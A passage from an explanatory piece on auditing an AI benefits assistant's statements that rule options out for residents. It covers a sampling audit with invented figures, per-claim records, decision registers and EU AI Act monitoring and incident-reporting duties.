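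Two people then label the same few hundred conversations separately and discuss every disagreement. If they can't agree on what "you may want to wait" means, using a model won't resolve the disagreement. The city revises its definitions, gives them to the model with examples, and has it label a full month of conversations. For every claim, the model must copy out the sentence that contains it. Ordinary software can check that the sentence appears in the conversation, which catches invented claims with almost no extra work.

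Next, people read a random sample of the conversations the model flagged and another of those it didn't, without knowing which is which. The results (invented) might be:

| | Conversations | Read by people | Contained a closing claim | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11,000 | 400 | 340 | 9,350 |
| Not flagged | 39,000 | 800 | 13 | 634 |
| Total | 50,000 | 1,200 | – | 9,984 |

In the flagged sample, 85% of the conversations contained a closing claim, so 15% were false alarms. The model found 9,350 of an estimated 9,984 such conversations, or 94%. The number it missed is the least certain figure in the table because it is based on only 13 cases found among 800 unflagged conversations. The true number could be from about 370 to 1,080.

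The city should read those 13 conversations closely. If the assistant steers residents elsewhere without saying "no" in most of them, the model is missing a whole type of claim, and that type may be wrong more often than the others. The city can add examples to the instructions and run the model again, but it then needs a fresh sample to measure the improvement. It should also repeat the check whenever the assistant changes, because a new version may phrase its refusals differently.

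All this gives a count of closing claims, the first number in the working formula. The random audit checks whether those claims are right, and it should include some conversations that the model didn't flag.

No classifier can find an option that the assistant never mentioned, so detecting those omissions still requires an expert list.

### A record for each claim

Once the city has found a claim, it can store the claim in a form that somebody can search. One conversation may need several records, since an assistant can rule out three benefits in one answer. Suppose the assistant told the mother with the four-year-old that she didn't qualify because she worked too few hours:

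| Field | Entry for this claim | What the city can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Option | Childcare subsidy | Calculate the loss for each benefit separately |
| Reason | Works under 20 hours a week | Find other claims that rest on the same rule |
| Stated confidence | Flat statement, no hedge | Check whether confident claims are right more often |
| What would change the answer | Not stated | Find people to contact when a fact or rule changes |
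| Whether she pursued it | Unknown after 90 days | Estimate how many people gave up |

The reason is often the most useful field. Suppose an official reviewing a complaint notices that the rule uses average hours over a month, while the assistant used the hours in the resident's latest week. A search for the same reason might return 180 other claims, and staff can recheck those households and contact them, including people who would never have complained. However, a language model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. The city can test this by replaying the conversation with longer hours. If the answer is still "no", something else is producing it.

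An audit can show whether an AI's stated confidence is a useful guide to its accuracy. If 2% of unhedged statements turn out to be wrong, compared with 8% of hedged ones, residents have good reason to check the hedged answers. If both rates are 4%, residents can't use the wording to judge how far to rely on an answer.

The fourth field will often be "not stated", and it should stay that way, because a model asked to complete the record may supply a plausible condition that the resident never saw. A better remedy is for the assistant to tell every resident what would change its answer, such as "You would qualify if you averaged 20 hours a week." The mother could then have corrected the mistake herself. Answers from before and after this change would not be comparable, so the city should record the date it was made.

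The hardest field to complete is whether the resident pursued the option. Some people say in the chat that they will apply anyway, and others click through to the form. For the rest, the city has to match conversations with applications, which requires an identifier and the resident's permission. A resident who leaves the chat after reading "you do not qualify" may still have phoned the office, so the record needs three possible entries: yes, no and unknown. If 60 of 1,000 people applied, 240 said they wouldn't and 700 are unknown, counting the unknowns as people who gave up would put the share who abandoned the option at 94%, when only 24% are known to have done so. Even a reliable "no" doesn't show that the resident gave up because she was told she didn't qualify.

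These records contain incomes, illnesses and family troubles, so the city should restrict access and delete the conversation text once it has served its purpose. The city can keep the ruled-out option, the reason and the outcome for longer in a form that doesn't identify anyone.

### Decision registers

An organisation that takes AI advice can keep a *decision register*, a list of the options it rejected, with the reasons and a date for reviewing them. Suppose an assistant tells a small manufacturer that selling in Canada is infeasible because certification would cost $50,000. The manager records the rejected option, the $50,000 estimate, its source and the price at which she would reconsider. If a colleague later gets a quote for $15,000, she can use the register to find the decision it affects.

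The fields are much like those in the city's records. A log includes every closing claim the assistant made, even those nobody thought important, whereas a register includes only the options somebody wrote down. The register therefore leaves out an idea that the manager dropped in ten seconds after reading one line of advice. But it contains her own reasons, which a log lacks, and it has an owner who can act when circumstances change. A company could combine the two by having software copy closing claims from its logs into a draft register, which the manager then trims.

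Reviewing the register of rejected options can also provide evidence about the adviser, if the reviewer separates claims that were wrong when made from those that became wrong later. The assistant made an error if certification cost $15,000 all along, but not if the price fell to that level last month. A company that reopened 10 of 100 rejected options might find that only 3 had been wrongly rejected at the time. It should review some entries chosen at random as well as those that look promising, because the promising ones alone may not be representative.

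The best-known evidence on considering more options comes from the management researcher Paul Nutt. In *Surprising But True* (1999), he examined 356 decisions in medium-sized and large organisations in the United States and Canada and found that about half had failed. Decisions failed more often when managers imposed a solution or limited the search for alternatives, and less often when they set objectives and searched without restrictions, or when they involved the people affected.

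This supports the idea that closing options early is harmful, but less strongly than it first appears. Nobody assigned managers to search widely or narrowly, and a manager with more time or an easier problem may both search more and succeed more. Nutt also judged success largely by whether the organisation carried out a decision and kept to it, and a company can faithfully carry out a poor plan. His managers were looking for alternatives before they decided, whereas a register helps afterwards. The case for registers therefore rests mainly on their low cost and on the fact that nobody can revisit a forgotten option. A company could test registers by having a random half of its teams keep one and counting how many rejected options each half later adopts successfully.

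### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some deployers to monitor their systems and keep logs. The duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what a deployer must do:

- monitor the system on the basis of the supplier's instructions for use
- keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as the deployer controls them, for a period suited to the system's purpose and at least six months
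- inform the supplier and the authorities, and suspend use, if there is reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it
- report any serious incident it has identified, first to the supplier (the "provider") and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities

None of these duties applied in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them:

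| High-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as deciding who is eligible for benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

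Sources disagree about when incident reporting begins. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 for the article on reporting. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same 2027 and 2028 dates as for the other duties. The bank's dates are the better guide in practice. The 2026 regulation didn't change the reporting article's date, but the reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

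A European city with a benefits assistant would first have to establish whether the assistant is high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of draft guidelines from 2026, lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. It also describes a possible exception for chatbots that give a case handler existing facts without evaluating eligibility. An assistant that takes a resident's income and answers "you do not qualify" is evaluating eligibility, and it gives its answer to the resident instead of a case handler. It would be unwise for the city to rely on the argument that only the benefits office decides, because the assistant's answer can end the matter before the office sees it.

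The man with double vision would have had no duties under the Act, because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for this kind of harm. It may be long enough to see whether a resident applies for childcare, but cancers missed at a screening can take two or three years to appear. The period must also suit the system's purpose, which could justify keeping logs longer, within the limits of data protection law. A deployer whose supplier holds the conversations should secure access to them in its contract.

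### Whether an omission is a reportable incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not require the AI to have recommended an action.

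The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) supports this reading. One of its examples of indirect harm involves a wrong closing claim, in which a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk and a doctor therefore misses a condition she would otherwise have identified easily. A deployer that identifies such a case should inform the provider within 24 hours. The provider then has at most 15 days to report to the authorities, or 10 if somebody has died. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties.

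The duty has several limits. The Commission's medical example may fall outside it, because providers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act and report other harm under the rules for devices. The draft also excludes incidents caused by unexpected user errors. A provider might argue that a doctor who stopped looking after a "low risk" result made such an error, but automation bias is well documented and therefore hard to call unexpected.

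Lost benefits are less likely to qualify than missed diagnoses. A mother who goes without a childcare subsidy has suffered no listed harm to her health or property. That leaves fundamental rights, where the Commission would count only breaches that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. Wrongly telling one applicant that she is ineligible would not count. Turning away every applicant of a certain ethnic origin probably would, and misreading a rule for all part-time workers would be a borderline case.

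Another difficulty is the draft's test of causation, which is whether the harm would probably not have occurred without the malfunction. Suppose a triage service wrongly tells people to stay at home and 300 do so, 200 of whom would have stayed at home anyway. If 30 of the 300 come to serious harm that prompt care would have prevented, the advice caused about 10 of those injuries, but the chance that it caused any particular one is only one in three. On a strict reading, none of the 30 is therefore reportable. The Act itself requires a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, which could be a lower standard, and final guidance could settle whether statistical evidence of this kind is enough.

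The reporting duty starts when somebody identifies an incident. The Act requires deployers to follow the supplier's monitoring instructions, but it does not specifically require them to sample closing claims or follow up with the people who received them. If the instructions cover only crashes and complaints, a deployer could comply and never find an omission to report. A supplier could change that by adding an audit of closed cases to its instructions for use, which deployers would then have to carry out.
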